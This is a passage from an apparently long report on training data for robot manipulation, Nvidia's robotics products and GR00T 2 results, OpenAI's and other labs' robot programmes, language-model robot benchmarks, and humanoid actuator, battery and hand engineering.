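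The time saved is larger for longer tasks. In *SuperSuit* (2026), collecting 410 demonstrations of crate stacking by teleoperation took about 31 hours. Collecting 10 by teleoperation and 400 from people using a wearable version of the controls took about 13 hours, and the robot was needed for less than one of those hours. The robot stacked the crates in 15 of 20 attempts when trained only on teleoperated demonstrations and in 13 of 20 when trained on the mixture, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

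Teleoperation recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from serious mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them, and adding more operators doesn't fix this. A robot that drifts slightly off course can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong.

### Video of people

People can record themselves with a head-mounted camera while they do their ordinary jobs, which makes video much cheaper per hour than teleoperation. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) lists several collections of human video. EgoDex has 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, EgoVerse began with 1,362 hours from 2,087 people, and HumanNet has a million hours of first- and third-person video. The paper's own training set includes only about 41,000 of HumanNet's hours, chosen after unsuitable material was removed.

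Video is difficult to train robots on because it contains no robot commands, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which describes another large collection of skilled work, calls its recordings "action-free". Developers have a few ways around this. They can use software to estimate the positions of the hand's joints in each frame, then train the model to predict how those joints will move. They can train a model to create its own code for the change between two frames and use that code in place of an action. Or they can train the model to predict the next few seconds of video, so that it learns what usually happens when somebody pulls a drawer or tips a cup. All three normally require some robot data afterwards to connect what the model has learned to a particular robot.

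Video also doesn't record force. A film of someone tightening a screw looks almost the same whether the screw is tight or half a turn short, but the person can feel the difference. Robot hands also differ from human hands in shape and strength, so a grip that works for a person may not work for a robot.

### Simulation

In a simulator, software calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move. Developers can run thousands of robots at once, record every position and force exactly, and reset a scene without manual work or damage to hardware. Simulation has worked well for walking, where the main contact is between feet and ground, but less well for handling objects, where small errors in simulating contact can decide whether a task succeeds.

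Friction is a simple example. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram part, which weighs about 4.9 newtons, between two flat pads. Each pad can support a weight equal to its squeezing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.5, each pad has to squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons. If the real part is oily and the coefficient is 0.3, each pad needs 8.2 newtons. A robot that learned in simulation to squeeze with 6 newtons would hold the virtual part but drop the real one. Developers often deal with this by varying the friction at random during training, which produces a firmer, more cautious grip that works for a steel bracket but can damage soft objects such as strawberries.

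Stiff contact is hard to calculate too. A simulator moves forward in small time steps, and when a plug touches the edge of a socket, the force can go from zero to very large within one step. If the simulator lets the two overlap slightly, the plug may slide in when a real one would jam. Soft materials take more work to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a shirt or a cable can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to track hundreds or thousands of points, and someone has to find out how stiff the real material is.

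Nvidia is trying to narrow this gap with Newton, an open-source physics engine that now works with its robot-training software, Isaac Lab 3.0. *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Docca, 2026), reports that the combination can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints, and that it trained a simulated hand up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version of Isaac Lab did with Nvidia's older engine. That figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated cable matches a real one.

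A newer approach replaces the physics calculation with a world model, a network trained on video to predict what a scene will look like next. Nvidia's current world model, Cosmos 3, can produce realistic video of rare situations and can also output joint angles and gripper positions, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. Google DeepMind similarly used Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulations for Gemini Robotics 2.5. A world model can render a towel more convincingly than most simulators, but because it learned from video, it can also show a plausible movement that would fail in reality.

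### Practice on real robots

The remaining source of training data is reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from its own scored attempts, as Chen and colleagues' humanoid did. The recordings include failures, and the robot touches real objects rather than simulated ones. But each attempt takes as long as the task itself, someone has to put the objects back, and the robot's joints wear out. The robot also needs some successes to learn from, so developers usually start with a model already trained on demonstrations. Tesla plans to have many humanoids practise at once in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

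In a cheaper variant, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Recordings of these corrections show how to recover from a bad position, which ordinary teleoperation leaves out.

### How Nvidia earns from each stage

Nvidia makes the GPUs on which most AI developers train their models, and it gives away much of the software that robot developers need. The title of The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026) sums up its strategy. A company that generates its training data in a simulator or a world model hires fewer robot operators and uses more GPUs.

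| Stage | Nvidia's current products | How Nvidia earns |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting video | 100,000 hours of free first-person video; EgoHand, which reconstructs hand movements | Processing video takes GPUs |
| Generating data | Cosmos 3, free to download | GPUs, and rented computing on DGX Cloud |
| Simulating | Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton, free | GPUs |
| Training the robot model | GR00T N1.7, free; GR00T 2, with release due in December 2026 | GPUs |
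| Running the robot | Jetson Thor and the Jetson T4000 | Sells the computer inside the robot |

Jetson computers matter most if robots become common, because every robot that runs its model on board needs one. Storyboard18's *Nvidia lays out full-stack push to become the Android of general-purpose robotics* (2026) puts the Jetson T4000's power draw at 40 to 70 watts, which a robot's battery can supply. The comparison with Android, the software Google lets other phone makers use, seems fair because Nvidia would supply nearly every robot maker and wouldn't need to guess which one will win.

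Nvidia (2026) announced in March that four of the largest makers of industrial arms, FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA, were putting Jetson modules into their controllers. According to the release, the four have more than 2 million installed robots, but most of those have no Nvidia computer. Nvidia also invests in robot companies, including the humanoid maker Figure, whose $675 million funding round it joined in 2024. However, most of the companies in its announcements are there because they use its products.

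### What GR00T 2 can do

GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented at a robotics conference in Austin on 9 November 2026, is a world action model. Unlike a VLA, it predicts the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. This lets Nvidia train it on ordinary video, against which Nvidia can check the predicted video but not the predicted movements. The training data included 402,730 hours of first-person video and 10,184 hours from a handheld gripper, and video of people made up 92 per cent of the total.

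The main test used 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with no demonstrations on that robot, 71 per cent with one demonstration per task and 95 per cent with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the extra training took about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), citing TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80 per cent after five demonstrations. This made an average above 80 per cent almost certain, so the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to performance on tasks that were not selected in this way. The other two figures are probably somewhat high for the same reason.

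In a more informative experiment on the value of video, Nvidia trained versions of the model with different shares of the 402,730 hours of human video, from none to all, and tested them on 72 tasks with a real two-handed robot. The score rose from 50 to 70 per cent, so the model got more than two thirds of its final score without any human video. iXBT calls the score a success rate, but *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, calls it progress, which would normally give credit for partly finished tasks.

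GR00T 2 can also learn skills from people and other robots. One robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it by watching people, with no teleoperation for that task, and succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts. Huxiu notes that the robot still needed general movement data from its own body.

The system did better on longer jobs when a reasoning model split them into steps. It assembled three kinds of toy from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts each, against 71 to 84 without the reasoning model. The planner was slow, and the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions when sorting rubbish. Infobae also reports that GR00T 2 takes no direct input from touch sensors and sometimes misses a screw that is only half turned, an error one would expect from a model that learned mostly from video.

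### Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up whose founders include former Google researchers, sells a model rather than chips or robots. Its π series of VLAs learns from many types of robot at once. The company trained the first, π0, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. The series does not depend on Nvidia's models, but π0.7, the April 2026 version, builds on Google's open Gemma 3 language model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 adds a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

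The company thinks the training method matters more than this design. Earlier models usually learned from a short label for each recording, such as "fold the shirt". *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model detailed descriptions, generated pictures of what the scene should look like at the next stage, and notes about the recording itself. Given information about how each task was done as well as what it was, a model can learn from data of mixed quality without copying the worst of it.

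Physical Intelligence has tested its models in places and on machines missing from the training data. The blogger rayansmalik reports in *Startups to Join* that an earlier model, π0.5, succeeded at about 80 per cent of tasks in homes it had never been trained in, although only 2.4 per cent of its training data came from mobile robots in homes. This is good evidence that data from elsewhere carries over. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a new robot using that model folded laundry without any laundry data from that robot. ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills* identifies the robot as a UR5e, an ordinary industrial arm, and says its results were comparable to those of experienced teleoperators. According to the website Live in the Future, the same model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that appeared in only two recordings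 in the dataset, though the underlying language model had presumably been trained on plenty of text about air fryers.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports Physical Intelligence's figures for a laundry business, where a robot folding clothes with the previous model ran without human help 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, one person overseeing 13 such robots would be helping one or another nearly all the time. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, declined to say when a system based on π0.7 might be ready for use outside the laboratory.

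### Does more data make a general robot?

The best evidence that more human video improves robot models comes from *EgoScale* (2026), the study behind GR00T N1.7. The researchers trained a model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video and measured how well it predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen. Each doubling of the data lowered the prediction error by the same amount. Performance on a real robot also improved, with average task completion rising from 0.30 after 1,000 hours to 0.71 after 20,000, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). *Motus2* (2026) found a similar trend for two-camera video over 2,000 to 20,000 hours, though only for prediction error.

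Nvidia calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity, a reference to the trends that persuaded language-model developers to spend billions on larger training runs. It can't hold for task completion indefinitely. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours is 4.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 0.095 to the completion score. At that rate the robot would complete every task by about 160,000 hours. GR00T 2 trained on more than twice that and scored 70 per cent on its 72 tasks. The robots and tasks were different, so this doesn't refute *EgoScale*, but it suggests that the gains slow as training data increases. The survey also notes that the robot in *EgoScale* had a human-like hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and that the method needed about 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data in addition to the video, so the result depended heavily on a small amount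 of well-chosen data.

In some studies, more demonstrations stopped improving results. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot's success at folding clothes rose from 34 per cent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 per cent with 120, and was 82 per cent with 160. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to situations that arise only when the robot acts by itself, and so never appear in expert demonstrations. They recommend human corrections instead of more demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one method succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts after 100 demonstrations and 35 of 40 after 200. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), which compared three methods on simulated tasks, extra demonstrations sometimes made results worse.

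Believers in scale can reply that these studies only added more of the same data. A hundred more hours of folding clothes teaches a model little, whereas a hundred hours of other tasks might teach it something about cloth, drawers or bottles that it can reuse. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) supports this up to a point. It trained 76 versions of a robot's control model and found that more varied training objects always improved performance on new objects, though by less each time. The π0.7 results are also consistent with this reply. Believers in scale could also say that the clothes-folding robot simply needed a different kind of data, since corrections are data too. That seems right, but it weakens the original claim considerably, because the useful data then has to come from robots that are already working and failing in front of somebody, and companies can't buy that by the hour from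 people with cameras on their heads.

Precision is a harder problem for the claim. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including pushing a peg into a hole, and found that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations. If doubling the data removes a fifth of the failures, for example, cutting failures to a tenth takes about ten doublings, or more than a thousand times the data. The authors also found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, N, depends on the permitted error, P, according to

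log N = a + b/(P − c),

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Suppose that c is 1 millimetre and that a robot needs 100 demonstrations when it can be 5 millimetres off and 300 when it can be 3 millimetres off. The formula then gives 2,700 demonstrations for 2 millimetres and about 219,000 for 1.5.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the shape of the curve. Real robots can partly avoid this curve by using touch, practising on the part itself, or relying on connectors that guide a plug into place. GR00T 2, directed by a reasoning model, plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 trials, an impressive result for a fiddly job, though the trials involved only one type of connector.

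## Robotics at OpenAI and the other AI laboratories

OpenAI worked on robots before it became famous for language models. Its first robotics team trained a mechanical hand in simulation. The company then closed the team, invested in other firms' robots for a few years, and started hiring roboticists again in 2025. By late 2026, Sam Altman was promising a humanoid robot, and OpenAI's general models could already steer robots it had not built.

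### Dactyl and the Rubik's Cube

OpenAI's first well-known robot system was Dactyl (2018), which controlled a commercial five-fingered hand to turn a lettered block in its palm until a chosen face pointed the right way. A neural network learned to move the fingers by reinforcement learning in a simulator, gaining about a hundred years of practice in roughly two days. OpenAI varied the simulated friction, weight and motor strength at random between attempts, as developers still do. The network also had a memory of each attempt so far, which let it adjust to the hand it was controlling. According to OpenAI's paper, the real hand typically managed 13 rotations in a row after this training, and none after training without the random variation.

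In 2019 OpenAI used the same technique to solve a Rubik's Cube, as Infobae's *Sam Altman confirmó un robot humanoide* (2026) recounts. Software automatically widened the range of variation whenever the simulated hand could handle the current range, and training totalled about 13,000 simulated years. A standard algorithm chose which face to turn, so the network only had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. OpenAI reported that the real hand succeeded in 60 per cent of trials when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20 per cent when it took 26, the hardest case. These figures come from only ten trials, which used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. Small errors add up over many turns, so a hand that gets each turn right 97 per cent of the time will finish 15 turns in a row about 63 per cent of the time, and 26 turns about 45 per cent.

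OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that the company did so because it thought it could reach general AI faster without robots and because robot training data was too scarce. Altman described more practical problems on his brother's podcast in 2025. According to UNIAN's *Через 5-10 лет по улицам будут ходить роботы-гуманоиды*, he said that the robot hand kept breaking and that the simulation didn't work properly.

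### Back to building robots

For the next few years OpenAI stayed involved in robotics by investing in and partnering with two humanoid robot makers, 1X Technologies and Figure (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). OpenAI began rebuilding its own robotics team in January 2025, and a month later Figure ended their partnership to rely on its own models.

According to Altman, the new team grew out of research on simulating the world with AI, led by Aditya Ramesh. It also absorbed the people behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after the company shut the Sora app down. Drawing on both groups makes sense if OpenAI wants to train robots with a world model, as Nvidia does. The Decoder found it unclear what the company wanted from robots and suggested that the real purpose might be training data.

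OpenAI's job listings show that it wants to design robot parts itself, including motors. By October 2026 it had 27 robotics vacancies. One of them, *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping*, involves developing stators and rotors, the fixed and turning parts of an electric motor. Another, *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure*, is for a test rig that puts actuators under load. Infobae also found vacancies in manufacturing and supply chains. Buying motors would be much quicker, which suggests that OpenAI expects either to need something that suppliers don't sell or to make a large number of robots. McKay, in *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs*, interpreted the first hardware listings as a hint of more than a million units. However, companies can seek people with mass-production experience long before they have anything to produce, and OpenAI has not announced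 a production target.

OpenAI already runs its own robots to gather data. The field engineer listing from section 1 describes a large site with "many deployed workcells, changing configurations, and little tolerance for downtime", where operators and technicians work in shifts. The engineer would diagnose mechanical, electronic and software faults and write instructions so that others could fix them. The advertised pay was $225,000 to $318,000, more than the $185,000 to $268,000 that OpenAI had offered its lead firmware engineer for robots.

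### The humanoid that Altman has promised

Altman said in interviews in August and September 2026 that OpenAI would build a humanoid robot, and a second wave of press reports followed in October. In the first interview, on 26 August, he told TIME that the company would "definitely" make one, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. In an episode of the Sources podcast released on 1 September, he was asked whether OpenAI was working on humanoids or on machines for data centres. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* reports that he answered "Both" and added that OpenAI would build robots of other shapes.

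In an interview with Fortune later that month, Sam Altman said he expected "a cool demo in 2027" but didn't think robots would be walking around the streets for several more years. In June 2025 he had similarly put humanoids on the streets five to ten years away. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from the same month, was more optimistic, suggesting that robots able to do real tasks might arrive in 2027. A demonstration is a much easier target, since a company can choose the task, rehearse it and show the best attempt. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the robot's final design or the tasks it would do. Humanoid.guide, citing Forbes, adds that there was no public prototype, delivery schedule or manufacturing partner.

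The clearest statement of what the robots are for is in the firmware listing, which says that in the short term the team is "focused on robots to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure". The longer-term goal is "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". Infobae's paraphrase leaves out the word "our", which may matter. "Our future infrastructure" could mean society's, but it could also mean OpenAI's own data centres, since the company spends heavily on computing. Altman's answer on the podcast makes the second reading more likely. Robots that support skilled workers would help an electrician or a technician get more done in a day, so each data centre would need fewer workers, though it would still need some. OpenAI has not yet reported any robot doing such work.

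OpenAI closed its first robotics team partly because language models were improving faster than robots. According to Shao, it broke up the second in November because language models had become good enough to control robots. The humanoid project may continue, since motors and test rigs need engineers whatever model controls the robot. But the change suggests that OpenAI no longer sees the robot's "brain", which Altman had called the hardest part, as a separate research problem.

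### How a general model steers a robot

Whereas a VLA outputs movements directly, many times a second, a general model such as GPT or Claude usually controls a robot by writing code. It receives a picture from the robot's camera and writes a short program, for example to walk two metres forward, turn left and lower both arms. The program calls functions that already exist for that robot, and control software converts these calls into motor commands. The model then receives a new picture and writes the next program. This requires no recorded demonstrations because the model relies on its existing knowledge of programming, geometry and everyday objects. However, each reply takes time, and the robot often stands still while it waits.

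Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested this approach in AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, released on 25 November 2026. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine language models steered a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid that Chen and colleagues used, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks, during which it could try out strategies and save instructions for itself. The scored attempts took place in scenes not used in practice, with different room layouts and lighting.

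| Model | Developer | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra finished 61 of its 100 attempts, and its score of 71.0 is higher because it includes partial credit. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and Laurente-Ticong says Astra also "aced" the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If "aced" means ten out of ten, those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it finished only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

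The tasks that went well mostly involve moving to a place or pressing or pushing something, while those that went badly involve holding things. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, it had the robot press the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. Artificial Analysis also tried a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile, but seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once.

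The robot's hands or the simulator's handling of cloth could be partly to blame. But Chen and colleagues got a real G1 to pack objects and pass plates almost every time after practice, which suggests that the robot's body can do much more than a language model gets it to do through code. A person picking up a plate constantly adjusts their grip by feel, while a program the model wrote several seconds earlier can correct only for situations its code already covers.

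The scores are rising quickly, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 28 points more than Fable 5.1. If the next versions improve as much, most of these tasks will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and the hands will be the main thing left to test. This matters for the dependence argument because a company that improves its general model for commercial reasons unrelated to robots could also develop a much better robot planner without deciding to.

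### Better controls for the same model

Some of the failures come from the software between the model and the robot, and fixing that software can be cheap. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, asked Astra to make a pair of robot arms stand three bottles upright. Astra made ten attempts with the original controls and ten with new ones, with the same limit on calls to the model for both. The new controls, which Robocurve had developed with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands at once, so the arms didn't have to wait for a new reply after each one.

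Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 per attempt to $12.72. If the controls had made no difference, a gap of five successes would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real despite the small sample. Because half the original attempts failed, the cost per success fell further, from about $329 to $12.72.

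The new figures are still far from practical. A person could probably stand three bottles up in ten seconds, or 360 times in an hour. The robot would need 24 hours to do that hour of work, at a cost of about $4,600 in AI processing alone. But the cost fell by more than 90 per cent without any change to the model, so today's prices are a poor guide to what the same job will cost in a year or two. Waiting also explains some of the slowness in AA-Robotics-Sim, where the simulated robot moved for only a small part of each session.

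Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and argues that they can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. This is true of the faster robots, since 20 hours at a third of a person's speed equals nearly seven hours of human work, but at a tenth of a person's speed it equals only two.

### General models against specialised ones

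Roboticists used to think that language models could help only with planning. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* quotes a roboticist who had been "fairly dubious" of the models because they could list the steps for making tea but did not solve the harder problem of getting a robot to pick up the teapot.

Results from a simulated test that Nvidia publishes suggest that this view is out of date. The test covers 120 tasks, with 10 or 25 attempts at each, and ranks language-model agents, VLAs and world action models together. In a June 2026 version of the ranking, a language-model agent called AMP1 came first, with 2,579 successes in 3,000 attempts (86.0 per cent). Another agent came second with 57.1 per cent. The best VLA scored 49.2 per cent, and the best world action model scored 46.2 per cent.

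This seems to contradict AA-Robotics-Sim, where the language models failed at grasping. The most likely explanation is that the agents in Nvidia's list had better tools. A language model can call a program that works out where to grip an object, or even call a VLA, and it then has to choose and combine tools more than control fingers. AMP1 also seems to have received depth measurements, which the VLA did not. So the comparison shows much more about the whole system than about the language model inside it.

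If agents of this kind keep their lead on real robots, the shortage of demonstrations that Nvidia and others are spending so much to overcome would matter less for many jobs. It is far from certain that they will. According to Robocurve's profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real robots. Epoch AI similarly notes that most robot demos show a machine tuned for one task in one setting, so nobody should assume that the skill carries over unless the developers have shown it.

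### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic has not announced a robot or a dedicated robot model. Its robotics work consists of experiments by its Frontier Red Team, which studies whether its models have dangerous abilities.

In Project Fetch, in August 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff, one of which could use Claude, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. At one point the robot nearly ran into one of the teams. Less than a year later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed, but it still had trouble moving the ball precisely. Anthropic notes that none of the tasks required the model to develop low-level control of the robot's movements. The robot could already walk, so the test mostly measured how fast someone could connect to it, read its sensors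 and write a program. Those are parts of a robot engineer's job, and Claude evidently does them much faster than a beginner.

The team went further in July 2026 with *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which gave several language models control of simulated and real machines, including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and the same kind of robot dog. The models gave orders ranging from direct motor commands to high-level instructions. No model could control the humanoid without a pretrained policy, a controller that had already learned to keep the robot moving and balanced. This fits the design of AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a separate controller did the balancing. A general model can apparently direct a humanoid, but only with a separately trained controller to keep it balanced.

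### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Xiaomi

Meta set up a humanoid group in 2025 inside Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. Press reports said that it planned to supply software and sensors to other robot makers, much as Google does with its models. Meta has also worked on world models, including V-JEPA 2 (2025), which it trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent when the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Moving one object across a table is an easy task by current standards, but 62 hours is far less robot data than the 23,500 hours of teleoperation used for GR00T 2.

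Microsoft does research on robot models but doesn't build robots. In January 2026 it announced Rho-alpha, a model for two-armed robots based on its Phi family of small language models. Rho-alpha uses touch-sensor readings as well as camera images, which addresses a weakness of models that learn mostly from video.

xAI has no known robot programme of its own. Elon Musk, who controls it, is building his humanoid at Tesla, so a shared owner gives xAI a possible route to robots without having to make any.

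Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, develops both robots and the AI models that control them. It showed a humanoid prototype, CyberOne, in 2022, and in early 2026 it released Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 4.7 billion parameters that anyone can download. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it also owns factories where it can test its robots.

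## How humanoid robots are built: Tesla's Optimus, Figure and their rivals

A robot's body limits how much a better control model can help. To repair a server or a power line, a humanoid has to lift and carry for hours, keep its balance, and grip small parts without dropping them or wearing out its own fingers. Makers now build legs, arms and torsos in broadly similar ways, but hand designs still differ a lot. Tesla cites the hand as one of the main reasons its Optimus robot won't reach outside customers before about the end of 2027.

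### Actuators

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's joint needs to move slowly with a lot of torque. Gears in the actuator trade speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and, friction aside, with a hundred times the torque. Most makers put rotary actuators in the shoulders and hips. Some, including Tesla, also use linear actuators, in which the motor turns a threaded screw that pushes on the limb like a piston.

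Heat limits how long a joint can work hard. Torque rises in proportion to the electric current, but the heat in the motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so twice the torque produces four times the heat. A robot with a 4-kilogram arm, holding a 10-kilogram part in one hand 60 centimetres out from the shoulder, needs about 71 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, 59 for the part and 12 for the arm. If the robot bends its elbow so that the part and the arm's centre of mass are half as far from the shoulder, the shoulder needs about 35 newton-metres and its motor produces a quarter of the heat. A payload figure therefore means little without the reach and the duration. Boston Dynamics, for example, gives its Atlas humanoid a limit of 50 kilograms for a brief lift and 30 kilograms for sustained work.

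Gears and screws also wear. A knee that bends once a second for 16 hours a day bends about 17 million times in 300 days, and each footfall sends a shock through the gear teeth. Thicker gears last longer but add weight that the other joints have to move. According to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks down after a few weeks.

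### Battery, sensors and on-board computer

The start-up Figure claims that its current humanoid, Figure 03, can work for about five hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. A battery of this size probably weighs about 12 kilograms, a fifth of the robot's weight. Adding a second one would extend the shift by less than five hours because the robot would use more power to carry the extra weight.

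Charging time constrains humanoid robots less than battery lifetime does. Figure 03 charges through its feet at 2 kilowatts while it stands on a pad. A full charge takes about 70 minutes, which would allow about 19.5 hours of work a day, close to the 20 hours that Epoch AI assumed in its comparison with human workers. Atlas avoids most of the wait by swapping its own battery in about three minutes. Lithium cells typically lose a fifth of their capacity after 1,000 to 2,000 full charges. A robot on Figure 03's schedule would charge nearly four times a day, so its battery would reach that point in roughly 8 to 17 months. The five-hour limit on each charge would also matter outdoors, for example on a power line far from any charger.

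The on-board computer draws power from the same battery. Nvidia's Jetson T4000, at 40 to 70 watts, would use 9 to 15 per cent of Figure 03's average power, and a larger control model would need more. Tesla plans to fit Optimus with its next chip, AI5, around April 2027. According to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of an earlier Tesla earnings call, AI5 is expected to have 40 times the performance of the current AI4.

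Sensors in the joints measure their angles, a motion sensor in the torso helps with balance, and cameras provide most of the robot's information about its surroundings. The robot's fingers hide an object from these cameras as they close on it, so Figure put an extra camera in each palm of Figure 03. The robot can also estimate force from the current in its motors. This works fairly well in a shoulder but badly in a finger, where friction in the tiny gears can be larger than the force of a light touch.

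### Why the hand is the hardest part

A robot finger has to push hard from a small space. Pressing with 30 newtons, about the weight of a three-litre bottle of water, at a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle takes 2.4 newton-metres of torque. A motor slim enough to fit inside a finger might produce 0.015, so it needs gearing of about 160 to 1, and every tooth in that gearing has to be small. Engineers can't just make the hand bigger, because each extra kilogram at the end of an outstretched arm adds about 6 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, and a thick finger won't reach behind a server rack.

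One solution is to move the motors into the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human tendons do. Tesla did this in the hand it showed in 2024, which has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as its predecessor. The fingers stay slim and can be strong, but the forearm becomes crowded, and the cables stretch, rub against their guides and have to pass through a wrist that bends in several directions. Figure reported in 2025 that the forearm was the hardware that failed most often in its trial at a BMW plant, because so many parts, cables and sources of heat shared the space. It simplified the wrist wiring for Figure 03.

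The hand also does the most repetitive work. A robot that picks up a part every ten seconds for 16 hours a day closes its fingers a million times in less than six months. Playtech reports that Tesla's engineers want fingers gentle enough for fragile objects and tough enough for millions of movements, and notes that a robot's skin, unlike a person's, doesn't grow back. He Xiaopeng, who runs the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that a dexterous hand tightening screws in a factory would last about a month, and that XPeng would instead start its IRON humanoid in jobs such as receptionist and tour guide.

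Few of these parts can be bought off the shelf. On Tesla's call of 21 October 2026, executives said that most of the robot's electromechanical design was settling down but that the hand still needed work on custom gears, structure and long-term reliability (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). StatementDog's summary of the call a year earlier also named the hand, along with the supply chain, as the biggest obstacle. In the weeks before the October 2026 call, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that the hand was still a problem.

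A late change to the hand also delays the software, because demonstrations recorded with the old hand become less useful. This may partly explain why Musk lists both Tesla's hand and its training data among the reasons for the delay.

### Does a robot hand need to learn by touch?

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor and co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that companies such as Tesla and Figure were collecting the wrong data. They hoped robots would learn dexterity from video of people working, but Brooks objected that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. The skin of the palm and fingers has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He cited experiments by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips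 could still see a match and move every muscle, but took about four times as long to pick it up and light it.

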